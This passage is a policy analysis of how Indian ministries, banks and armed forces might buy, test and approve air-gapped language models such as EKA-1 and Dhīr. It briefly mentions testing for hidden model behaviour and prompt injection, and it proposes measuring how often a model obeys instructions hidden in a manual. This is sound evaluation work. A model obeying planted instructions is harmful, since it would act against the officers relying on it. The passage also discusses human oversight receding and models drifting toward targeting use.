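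Awarding a contract to the lowest bidder is also a poor way to get a model that answers well in Odia. Finance ministry instructions from 2021 allow a ministry to score some service contracts on quality as well as price, with at most 30 per cent of the marks for quality. Under the usual formula, a bidder that scored 20 points out of 100 more for quality than the lowest bidder would still lose if its price was more than about 9 per cent higher. The ministry can protect itself better by setting a minimum test score and opening price bids only from bidders that reach it.

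Two other purchasing rules affect the choice of model. Ministries can waive their usual requirements for past turnover and experience when a recognised startup bids, which would help Soket, founded in 2019 and reported to have no paying customers. In 2020 the finance ministry began requiring bidders from countries that share a land border with India, including China, to register with a government committee first. Procurement rules would not stop a ministry from downloading Alibaba's free Qwen weights, because it would be buying nothing from Alibaba. Any objection would have to come from the security officer.

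### The AI bill of materials

Before accepting the system, the ministry should ask for an AI bill of materials, a list of everything that went into the model and everything it needs to run. CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM* (2025) specify 19 items for it. The guidelines recommend that every government and public-sector body demand the list when it buys AI, keep one for each system it uses, and update it whenever the model changes. They were the first official Indian guidance to extend the software bill of materials to AI.

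A ministry could already complete part of the list for EKA-1 from what Soket has published.

| Item | Entry for EKA-1 in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developer and licence | Soket AI; Apache 2.0 |
| Software and hardware | A serving program such as vLLM; one 80 GB graphics processor for the 8-bit version |
| Performance | Scores on 11 general tests, none on the ministry's own files |
| Data sources | Web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing, books and synthetic text |
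| Names, versions and limits of datasets | Ask Soket for a full list |
| Unsuitable uses | Ask Soket, then add the results of the ministry's own tests |
| Known vulnerabilities | Soket had published no safety results |
| Digital signature | Ask Soket for a signature that covers the exact files |

The dataset entry is the most valuable, because it would let an auditor ask whether a suspicious source had entered the training data, but it is also the hardest to complete without the developer. In an invented example from CERT-In, a software company building an application for the government writes the missing lists for two suppliers' components itself. That can work for ordinary software, because an engineer can often identify its parts by examining the program, but no integrator can work out from EKA-1's weights which web pages Soket used.

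CERT-In recommends keeping a record of a model's lineage (its versions, retraining and modifications), but doesn't include it among the 19 required items. A dishonest seller who had fine-tuned Qwen could therefore describe only the fine-tuning data. The ministry should ask for the name of any base model and for the same 19 items about that model.

CERT-In also wants suppliers to issue a notice when someone finds a vulnerability, stating whether the product is unaffected, affected, fixed or still under investigation. It recommends a real-time link between the bill of materials and vulnerability databases. An isolated server cannot have that link, so staff would keep a copy of the bill of materials on a connected computer, check it against new warnings there, and carry any fixes across. CERT-In asks organisations to encrypt bills of materials and control access to them. An intruder who read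 the copy would know which software ran behind the air gap.

CERT-In's guidelines on bills of materials are voluntary and not legally binding, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025), although the text says several times that suppliers "must" provide one. A ministry can make this binding by writing the requirement into a supplier's contract. For banks, the Reserve Bank issued an advisory on software bills of materials in November 2024, according to KPMG's *SBOM in India's regulatory landscape* (2025). CERT-In extended its guidelines to AI eight months later.

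### Testing, audit and approval

The ministry can send its hardware to a government laboratory for testing. The Ministry of Home Affairs lists laboratories run by STQC, MeitY's testing and certification arm, and by DRDO, the defence research agency. CERT-In's guidelines on AI name no laboratory that would check a model's answers, so the officers and the security team have to check them using questions from their own files. MeitY's AI Safety Institute, which works through universities and other partners, would be a sensible place to ask for help with hidden behaviour and prompt injection.

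An outside auditor, normally chosen from CERT-In's panel of approved firms, then checks the servers, the user accounts and the system's isolation from other networks. Many of these firms have years of experience with websites and networks, but a website audit would not reveal whether the search software shows an officer a file he is not cleared to read. The contract should specify a test for this, in which the auditor logs in as officers with different clearances and tries to open the others' files from each account.

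A pilot can begin with 20 officers and files classified no higher than restricted. If each officer asks 20 questions a day for 60 working days, the pilot produces 24,000 answers. Reviewers could check a random 400 of them against the original files. If 90 per cent were right, the accuracy across all 24,000 would probably be within about 3 points of that. Reviewers should also record how long the officers spent checking and correcting answers, because a letter drafted in ten seconds saves no time if fixing it takes the officer as long as writing it would have.

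The ministry would then need two approvals. *Guidelines on Information Security Practices for Government employee*, from the statistics ministry (MoSPI), allows government staff to use only software on a list authorised by the chief information security officer. The officer would add a specific version of EKA-1 and its serving program to that list, so a new version would need a new entry. The ministry's information security steering committee makes the wider decision. The Secretary chairs it, and its members include the head of IT, the security officer, the financial adviser and a representative of either MeitY or the agency that protects critical infrastructure. The committee must also approve any departure from the Home Ministry's guidelines, with written reasons, a risk assessment and any extra safeguards.

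Ministries would probably have to depart from the guidelines to transfer the model. The guidelines bar USB drives, removable hard disks and rewritable discs from official computers, and require ministries to disable USB ports unless the head of department authorises them for operational reasons. A ministry cannot update an isolated server under a complete ban on removable media. A write-once disc is the easiest option to justify because it is not among the banned examples, but the committee should still approve the procedure.

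After approval, system administrators run the server and the security officer reviews its logs. The guidelines require a thorough risk assessment at least every three months for systems with classified data, and once a year for others. They also forbid suppliers from having unsupervised access, so an employee must watch Soket's engineers whenever they visit, and the engineers need background checks first. CERT-In's 2022 directions require organisations to report serious cyber incidents within six hours. Staff on an isolated site need a named person with an internet-connected computer who can file these reports, even at night.

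### Sarvam and the Aadhaar authority

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs Aadhaar, the identity system that holds the fingerprints and other details of more than a billion people. In March 2025 it agreed to use a system from Sarvam inside its own data centre. This agreement is the best-documented Indian precedent for a civilian body that wants an isolated model.

UIDAI's agreement with Sarvam AI took effect on 18 March 2025 for one year and could be extended for another, according to the Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI partners with indigenous GenAI Company Sarvam AI* (2025). Sarvam's system, which UIDAI owns, was to speak with residents in ten languages, ask whether enrolment centres had overcharged them, and warn them of suspicious attempts to use their identity. The announcement describes the system as "hosted on-premise within an air-gapped UIDAI infrastructure"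 and promises that no data will leave that infrastructure.

Sarvam AI's *Aadhaar activates voice agents for 4 crore Indians* reports that the voice agents have served 4 crore (40 million) residents. They now also verify the age of people over 70 and guide pensioners through the yearly proof that they are alive. In Sarvam's account, UIDAI's chief executive, Bhuvnesh Kumar, says the project shows that critical systems can use AI without giving up sovereignty.

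These results are good evidence that an Indian company can install a model inside a government data centre and run it for a very large number of people, but they don't show how well the model works. Sarvam AI gives no error rate, count of false fraud warnings, cost or comparison with a human call centre. Its figures are also inconsistent, with 4 crore in one place and 4 to 6 crore in another.

A system that speaks to pensioners by telephone or sends warnings to residents is not airgapped in the strict sense, because its calls and messages have to travel over outside networks. Its models and records may well sit on isolated servers behind a narrow, guarded link, which would protect them much better than an ordinary connection. But a ministry that copied this design for secret files would be leaving a link through which data could get out.

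The terms of Sarvam's agreement with UIDAI are harder to copy than the technology. Sarvam's staff built the system as volunteers, under a UIDAI policy for working with industry. Sarvam gained a famous customer and experience at enormous scale, which may have been worth more to it than a fee. A company cannot provide volunteers to fifty ministries, and the announcement includes no price that other departments could budget from. The agreement is also short and would end in March 2027 even with the extension. UIDAI would then own a system that depends on people who know how to maintain it.

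UIDAI's workload also suits an isolated system unusually well. If the 40 million residents each made one three-minute call, spread over a year of ten-hour days, about 550 calls would be in progress at any moment. That would keep a group of servers busy, whereas the 200 officers used about 1 per cent of one chip. A ministry with a large public helpline has a better economic case for its own hardware than one that would use it only for a few hundred officers and their files.

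### Pennant, Bajaj Finance and EKA-1

The clearest route for EKA-1 into banks is through Pennant Technologies, a Hyderabad company that sells software to lenders and invests in Soket. According to *Pennant Technologies Invests USD 2 Million in Soket AI* (2026), a company press release that Business Standard carried as sponsored content, the two companies will evaluate Soket's models and its software for long tasks, with the aim of using them in Pennant's banking agents, document processing and debt collection. They also plan to build language models for banking, and agents for identity checks, customer enrolment, collections, compliance and fraud detection.

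This is more useful to a bank than a free download, because Pennant already knows how its customers' loan systems work and can connect a model to them. Pennant's founder and chief executive, Rama Raju, said he saw a need for local models that regulated institutions could run on their own infrastructure. But the companies did not name any bank that had agreed to use the result, and they gave no date or test scores. In December, Evertiq still described EKA-1 as under development for banking and other critical sectors.

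Bajaj Finance, one of India's largest non-bank lenders, could be an important customer and could test EKA-1 on its own loan records. So far it appears only as an investor. Its investment suggests interest, but the announcements mention no plan for it to use the model in its own lending.

Pennant's tasks carry different risks, and a bank would do well to begin with compliance. There, an employee might ask which Reserve Bank circular applies to a loan and read the cited paragraph before acting. That suits a model that performs best when it answers from a supplied passage. An agent that contacts customers about overdue debts is riskier, because a wrong amount or an unlawful threat does harm before anyone at the bank sees it.

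A local model also creates another store of data to protect. According to *Fight AI With AI* (Subhedar, 2026), the State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, confirmed on 21 October 2026 that some customers' phone numbers, addresses and loan details had been exposed. A search index built for EKA-1 would hold much the same information in one place. Running the model in-house keeps that information away from a foreign AI company, but protecting it from theft then depends on the bank's own security.

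### What free weights do not include

When MeitY's secretary, Krishnan, launched the models, he presented their ability to run in isolation as a way to get slow-adopting companies to use AI. The Reserve Bank's surveys from early 2025 support his description of adoption as slow. Of 612 banks, lenders and other institutions, only 127, about 21 per cent, were using or developing AI. The smallest urban cooperative banks reported no use. In a more detailed survey of 76 institutions, 67 per cent were exploring at least one use of generative AI, but most of these projects were experiments such as internal chatbots.

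The surveys give less support to his remedy. Institutions named a shortage of AI staff, high costs, poor data, too little computing power and legal uncertainty as the main barriers. An isolated model makes the first two worse, because the bank has to buy the hardware and employ people to run it, and it doesn't improve poor data. About 35 per cent of respondents were already using a public cloud, and the report found a general preference for cloud systems because they were cheaper and easier to expand.

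Krishnan's case is stronger on sensitive data. Institutions listed privacy among their major risks and hesitated to use AI in customer services partly because the data was sensitive. Running a model on the bank's own servers addresses that concern. But the institutions also worried about bias and about decisions they could not explain, and running EKA-1 locally does not make its answers easier to explain.

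The free Apache 2.0 licence provides the weights as they are, without support or a warranty, so Soket has no obligation to a user if the model fails. A bank that wanted one engineer on call at all hours would need about five people to fill that post, allowing for leave. Soket has a team of 20, so four such customers would occupy the equivalent of its entire staff, unless they shared engineers or hired a larger Indian IT company to handle routine faults.

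Banks would also remain liable for their models' errors. The Reserve Bank of India committee insisted that a bank must compensate customers for losses that its AI causes, however automated the decision. It proposed that supervisors show some leniency for a first failure, but only if the bank had taken precautions such as independent audits, incident reports and deliberate attempts to make the model fail. Few institutions could have met that condition in 2025. Of the 127 using AI, 18 per cent kept audit logs and 14 per cent monitored performance in real time. A bank could seek a contract that makes Soket share the cost of errors, but the value of that promise would depend on Soket's finances, and its entire seed round was $27 million, most of it in computing and storage.

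Shared infrastructure might solve more of these problems than another free model. The committee suggested that the Reserve Bank or similar bodies run computing centres, initially with GPUs from the IndiaAI Mission, where small institutions could rent isolated space and pay for what they use. If 20 small banks each had as much work as the 200 officers, they could share engineers and a single chip, which would run at about a quarter of its capacity. The cost per million tokens would fall from about $35 to $1.74. Each bank would give up a fully separate machine, but no rule requires one for ordinary bank data.

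The committee suggested that the Reserve Bank consider ₹5,000 crore for shared data, computing and research, and another ₹1,000 crore a year for five years. The total of ₹10,000 crore would almost match the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. A small cooperative bank could then test EKA-1 against other models for the price of a few hours' computing, before hiring anyone or buying a server.

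## How the armed forces would adopt them

The armed forces mostly cannot choose whether an air gap is worth the extra work, as a ministry can, because they already keep their operational networks off the internet. Any language model they use on those networks has to run inside them. The Army says it uses an airgapped AI platform called EKAM, and in October 2026 the joint headquarters of the three services signed a five-year agreement with Sarvam. No military contract or trial appears in the launch or funding reports for EKA-1, Dhīr or Chariot-1.

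### From headquarters to a valley with no signal

The armed forces use separate networks both for secrecy and because the networks have to keep working in a war, when an enemy may cut public cables or disable a telecom company. The Air Force has run its own fibre network, AFNET, since 2010, and the Defence Communication Network has linked the three services since 2016. An officer in Ladakh could send a question over such a network to a model in Delhi without crossing the air gap.

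A headquarters data centre has steady power, cooling and technicians, so a model's size matters least there. It could run Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB processor, or a much larger foreign open-weight model on several. Sharing the system between the services is harder. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, writes that India's defence and intelligence organisations are each building AI separately, and recommends common infrastructure and data standards. This would avoid paying for the same work several times. But one index for all three services would hold many more compartments than a ministry's, and a mistake in its access rules would expose more.

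A brigade in the field might have a single server in a vehicle, running on a generator. EKA-1 suits this level best because it can serve a hundred long conversations from one processor. Terrain, weather or jamming can break the link to headquarters, so the brigade needs its own copy of the model and the documents. If the brigade had a satellite link of 256 kilobits a second, a 20-page order, about 50 kilobytes of text, would arrive in under two seconds. The four-bit version of EKA-1 would take nearly five days even if nobody else used the link, so new models have to come by road.

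A patrol with no signal could use Dhīr 2B, which is small enough to run on a phone or tablet. If a soldier lost the device or an enemy captured it, the documents and the log of questions on it might be a serious loss. The model's weights would not be, since anyone can download them. The Army should encrypt the device and load only the manuals that the patrol needs.

### What the services already use

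EKAM offers chat, translation, summaries and document tools behind an air gap, according to Millennium Post's *Indian Army showcases dual-use AI technologies at India AI Summit*. Aviation & Defence Universe's article of the same title (2026) described the applications that the Army presented at the summit in February as "in use". This is the best evidence that Indian forces already run a language model in isolation, but it comes from the Army's own presentation, and "in use" could mean in one office or across the whole Army.

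Security Risks, a defence analysis site, calls EKAM "fully indigenous" and says it does not depend on foreign software or external cloud systems. That may be truer of the platform than of its model, since an Army team could write the chat program and access controls itself, then load a foreign open-weight model. Gowri wrote in 2025 that India was using open-source language models on Western cloud systems, so Indian models were probably not yet the norm. Any officer who has to approve EKAM for secret files should ask which base model it uses.

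Other projects are at earlier stages, or their use is less clear.

| Project | Public status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EKAM | In use, according to the Army | Chat, translation and document work |
| Talwar | On the Army's 2025 list of AI solutions; extent of use unclear | Small language model |
| The Army's military-specific model | Promised in October 2025 for about April 2026 | Upgrade to the Army's existing AI tools |
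| Neuralix AI's platform | Unveiled by the defence minister | Language model for defence work |
| CoRover's AI lab | Army has selected the company | Teaching soldiers to build AI agents |
| Sarvam's agreement | Signed in October 2026 | Applications for all three services |
| EKA-1, Dhīr and Chariot-1 | No military buyer or trial named | Defence is an intended use of EKA-1 and Dhīr |

Talwar appears in an Army volume of 100 digital projects, 60 of them in its AI section, according to Organiser's *Digitalisation 3.0 and the rise of an AI-ready Indian Army* (2025). Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni promised a military-specific model, according to Kumar's *AI widely used in Op Sindoor* (2025). CoRover's lab will use the company's BharatGPT model, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Indian Army selects CoRover AI to build Sovereign AI Lab*, which reads like a company announcement.

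The Sarvam agreement matters most for EKA-1's prospects because it brings another IndiaAI Mission model to the armed forces. Sarvam received ₹246.72 crore in financial and computing support under the Mission, according to PIB. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) reports that Sarvam will build applications for operations, training and decision support, using models including its 105-billion-parameter model. The agreement lasts five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026).

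Sarvam's agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which sets a framework for projects but is not a purchase. Sarvam promised to deploy the work on "sovereign infrastructure", which need not be airgapped. Even so, Soket now has a rival with a much larger model and an agreement that covers every service. Soket's best opportunity is probably the field server, where EKA-1's low memory use matters more.

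### Buying through a commander's budget

The services pay for repairs, supplies and other running costs from a revenue budget, and for major new equipment from a capital budget. The revenue route is usually simpler, and in June 2026 the defence ministry widened it. New rules delegate purchases worth more than ₹1.25 lakh crore (₹1.25 trillion) a year to the services, according to ANI's *Rajnath Singh Releases DFPDS-2026 for Rs 1.25 Lakh Crore Defence Boost* (2026). The rules also double officers' spending limits for research and replacing imports.

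The server for 200 officers in the earlier example costs about $25,000 a year to run, so a senior commander might well be able to approve one. Approval would also depend on what the server is for. According to Business Standard's *Beyond financial powers* (2026), the rules for spending on indigenisation emphasise Indian replacements for imported parts and support for equipment already in service. An assistant for mechanics who repair old vehicles fits those priorities better than a new intelligence system would.

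### Challenges for startups

A company whose model needs more development can apply to the iDEX innovation programme. A service publishes a problem, companies propose solutions, and the winners receive grants to build prototypes that the service can test and later buy. Standard iDEX grants go up to ₹1.5 crore. ADITI, a scheme within iDEX for critical technologies, offers up to ₹25 crore, and the company must normally match the grant with its own money.

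Neuralix AI, a startup from Karnataka, built its defence language model under the second round of ADITI, according to The Defense Post's *Neuralix AI Fires Up India’s Military Tech Revolution With Homegrown Defense AI*. Sarvam's support from the IndiaAI Mission was almost ten times the largest ADITI grant, which suggests that an ADITI grant is better suited to adapting a model to military work than to training a large one from scratch.

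In 2022 the defence ministry said that buying a successful iDEX product would take about 22 weeks from formal approval to contract. That does not include the time needed to build and test the prototype. The Week's *From labs to battlefields* (2026), an opinion article, argues that testing facilities have lagged behind policy and that few people understand both AI and defence. A company as small as Soket could benefit more from one engineer who knew how a brigade keeps its records than from a slightly larger grant.

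### The Defence Acquisition Procedure

Large capital purchases follow the Defence Acquisition Procedure (DAP). Chapter VIII covers software-heavy projects and, as Gowri notes, explicitly includes those whose main product is an AI system's output. A service states its need and obtains approval, then invites bids, checks them on paper, holds trials and negotiates a price.

*Decoding the Draft Defence Acquisition Policy*, from Outlook Business, lists five buying categories in the 2020 procedure. The preferred one is for equipment that Indian companies have designed, developed and manufactured, and the last resort is a purchase from anywhere in the world. The preferred category requires at least 50 per cent Indian content, and a draft of a new procedure would raise this to 60 per cent, according to Aviation Space India.

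The ₹60 lakh server in the earlier example, with ₹45 lakh of imported parts, would fail either test. A contract that also included Indian software work and support could pass if evaluators counted that work. Its total value would have to reach ₹90 lakh for 50 per cent Indian content, or ₹112.5 lakh for 60 per cent. Adding less than a year and a half of support at ₹40 lakh a year would be enough to reach either total. Soket would therefore do better to bid for a complete system than for a server alone, perhaps with a larger partner such as state-owned Bharat Electronics.

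The defence ministry published the draft Defence Acquisition Procedure (DAP) 2026 on 10 February (Aviation & Defence Universe, *Inviting comments on the draft Defence Acquisition Procedure (DAP) 2026*, 2026). Outlook Business expected it to take effect on 1 April, but in November Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026) still described the 2020 procedure as in force. A company preparing a bid should check which procedure applies.

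Several changes in the draft would help a small AI company. The law firm JSA (2026) lists faster purchases of rapidly developing technologies and compensation for every company that passes the trials. The draft would also allow purchases from a single Indian supplier whose product is at least a realistic prototype. Winners of iDEX challenges would get five years of assured orders and could improve the product in stages, which suits a language model much better than a single delivery of a finished product.

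The armed forces need to buy models quickly because models change fast. Pant and K, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, put the cycle for AI and similar technologies at 18 to 36 months. Soket plans to replace EKA-1 with a much larger model within months. If the Army spent three years buying EKA-1 by name, it would receive an obsolete product. The contract should instead specify the task and the test score, and let the supplier offer a newer model that passes. India has not yet shown that it can speed up acquisition as Ukraine has. Business Standard reports that Ukraine cut its average time for acquiring a new capability from about 11 years before the 2022 invasion to 18 months.

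Money is less of a constraint. The defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, told Indian industry in October to expect three quarters of a modernisation budget of up to $25 billion a year. Under the draft, a high-risk development project could receive 70 per cent of its prototype costs, up to ₹400 crore, according to Pant and K. That maximum is more than Sarvam's support from the IndiaAI Mission and could probably pay for training a military model from scratch.

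Ownership could be more contentious. According to Janes, the draft would give India the intellectual property in products developed under it and control of source code and upgrades. The Army could run and adapt EKA-1 if it had the model's weights, but it would also need Soket's training data and software to rebuild it. Soket might resist handing over work it owns and hopes to sell to banks.

The services would have to vet a company's owners, premises and engineers before any of those engineers handled classified manuals. Vetting can be slow, and a company that waits for a contract before starting it may delay its own trial. In the meantime, both sides could find the obvious faults by testing the model with unclassified manuals.

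### Trustworthy AI and the missing brake warning

On 17 October 2024 the Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the head of DRDO launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework (DRDO, 2024). DRDO's Scientific Analysis Group developed it. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy, according to Gowri. Suma Varughese, a DRDO director general, called it a risk-based assessment, according to Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare*. Under a risk-based assessment, a system whose mistakes can kill people needs stricter tests than one that drafts leave forms.

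The announcements describe principles but give no pass marks, so an evaluator has to turn each principle into a measurable test. Suppose a field workshop wants Dhīr on a tablet to summarise English vehicle manuals for mechanics who ask questions in Hindi. A mechanic asks how to replace a truck's brake hose. The manual gives 14 steps and a warning to remove air from the brake line before driving. Dhīr's summary gives all 14 steps correctly but omits the warning, so a mechanic who relies on it may leave air in the line, and the truck may fail to stop.

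| Principle | What to measure before use |
|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Wrong values, missing steps and missing warnings; whether rewording a question changes the answer |
| Safety and security | How often the model obeys an instruction hidden in a manual; what a stranger can read on a lost tablet |
| Transparency | How many steps cite a page that supports them; whether the screen shows the manual's edition |
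| Fairness | Accuracy in each language the mechanics use |
| Privacy | Who can read the questions, which show who asked and which vehicles are broken |

The first row needs a large test, because dangerous omissions may be rare. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, examiners would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no such error. At 15 minutes an answer, this would take ten experienced mechanics about two weeks. If the examiners found one such error, they would have to fix the cause and test again with new questions.

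Testing whether a model is equally accurate across languages also takes many questions. If its true accuracy were 95 per cent in Hindi and 90 per cent in Tamil, a mechanic using Tamil would get twice as many wrong answers as one using Hindi. Examiners would need about 435 questions in each language for a good chance of detecting that gap.

Examiners should also compare the assistant with the paper manual. The same mechanics could do similar jobs with each while supervisors record the time taken and the mistakes. An assistant that makes a few errors might still be an improvement if tired mechanics working from a 900-page book make more. The workshop should reject it if it saves ten minutes a job but leads to more brake failures.

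Safety checks and final approval have to stay with people. The mechanic should open the cited page before any step that affects brakes, steering, fuel or weapons, and a qualified supervisor should inspect the vehicle and sign for its return to service. The supervisor should work from the manual, because checking the repair against Dhīr's summary would miss any warning the summary left out. The assistant should not have permission to mark a repair as complete.

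ETAI is weakly enforced so far. Gowri writes that Indian defence AI relies on organisations' internal practices, with no explicit, enforceable rules and no penalties for non-compliance. A service could correct this by making payment under its own contracts depend on passing the tests.

### Objections and official replies

Critics can fairly say that nobody has shown these models to be reliable in military work. DRDO's chairman, Samir Kamat, said at the ETAI launch that reliability and robustness were now essential to prevent mission failures. Lieutenant General Sahni answered more practically in October 2025, saying that the Army had used its own software and AI tools extensively in Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, to speed up decisions and improve awareness of the battlefield.

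His statement is evidence that officers found AI tools useful in combat, but it provides little evidence about language models, since the Army's military-specific model was still six months away. An independent count of the tools' errors during the operation would be more persuasive than an account from the service that built them.

Faster decisions also increase the risk that people will rely on a model without checking it. The workshop could measure this by slipping 100 answers it knows are wrong into a trial and counting how many the mechanics catch. Suppose they catch 80 at a normal pace and 50 with half the time. If 2 per cent of the assistant's real answers are wrong, mechanics would act on 40 wrong answers out of every 10,000 at a normal pace and 100 with half the time. The model would be equally accurate in both cases, so testing it alone would not show the difference.

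Officials usually reply that a human stays in charge, and the Sarvam agreement says the services will keep human oversight of operational decisions. The protection this gives depends on how much time and information that person has. An officer who must approve 60 suggestions an hour has a minute for each, and may stop looking closely after a long run of good ones. Gowri describes human control as receding in stages, with people first taking part throughout, then supervising and stepping in when necessary, and finally leaving the system to run with minimal intervention. On this view the human check is a stage of adoption, so officials who offer it as a safeguard should also say who may remove it and on what evidence.

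Models that become outdated between updates are a more manageable problem. The draft DAP's staged improvements would help, as would a regular supply of new documents. Gowri warns that graphics processors, too, sometimes arrive so late that they are already outdated. A brigade should set an expiry date for each model and repeat a short test on that date, instead of waiting for complaints.

The least well-answered objection is that a model approved for paperwork may gradually come to help choose targets. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists research, knowledge management, training and decision support among the areas of work under the Sarvam agreement. Sarvam's own account, reported by IANS, adds "target acquisition" and combining data across the sensors that find a target and the weapons that strike it. Sarvam also says that the services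 will share foundation models and that lessons from one service's projects can inform the next.

The services could reasonably use one model for both purposes, but evidence that it works for one does not show that it works for the other. Three thousand correct summaries of truck manuals would be almost no evidence that the same model could tell an ambulance from an ammunition truck in an intercepted report. EKA-1's licence would not prevent such a change of use, so the services would have to control it themselves. They would need to approve each model for a named task and require a new assessment, by people outside the unit that wants the change, before anyone connects the model to a targeting system.
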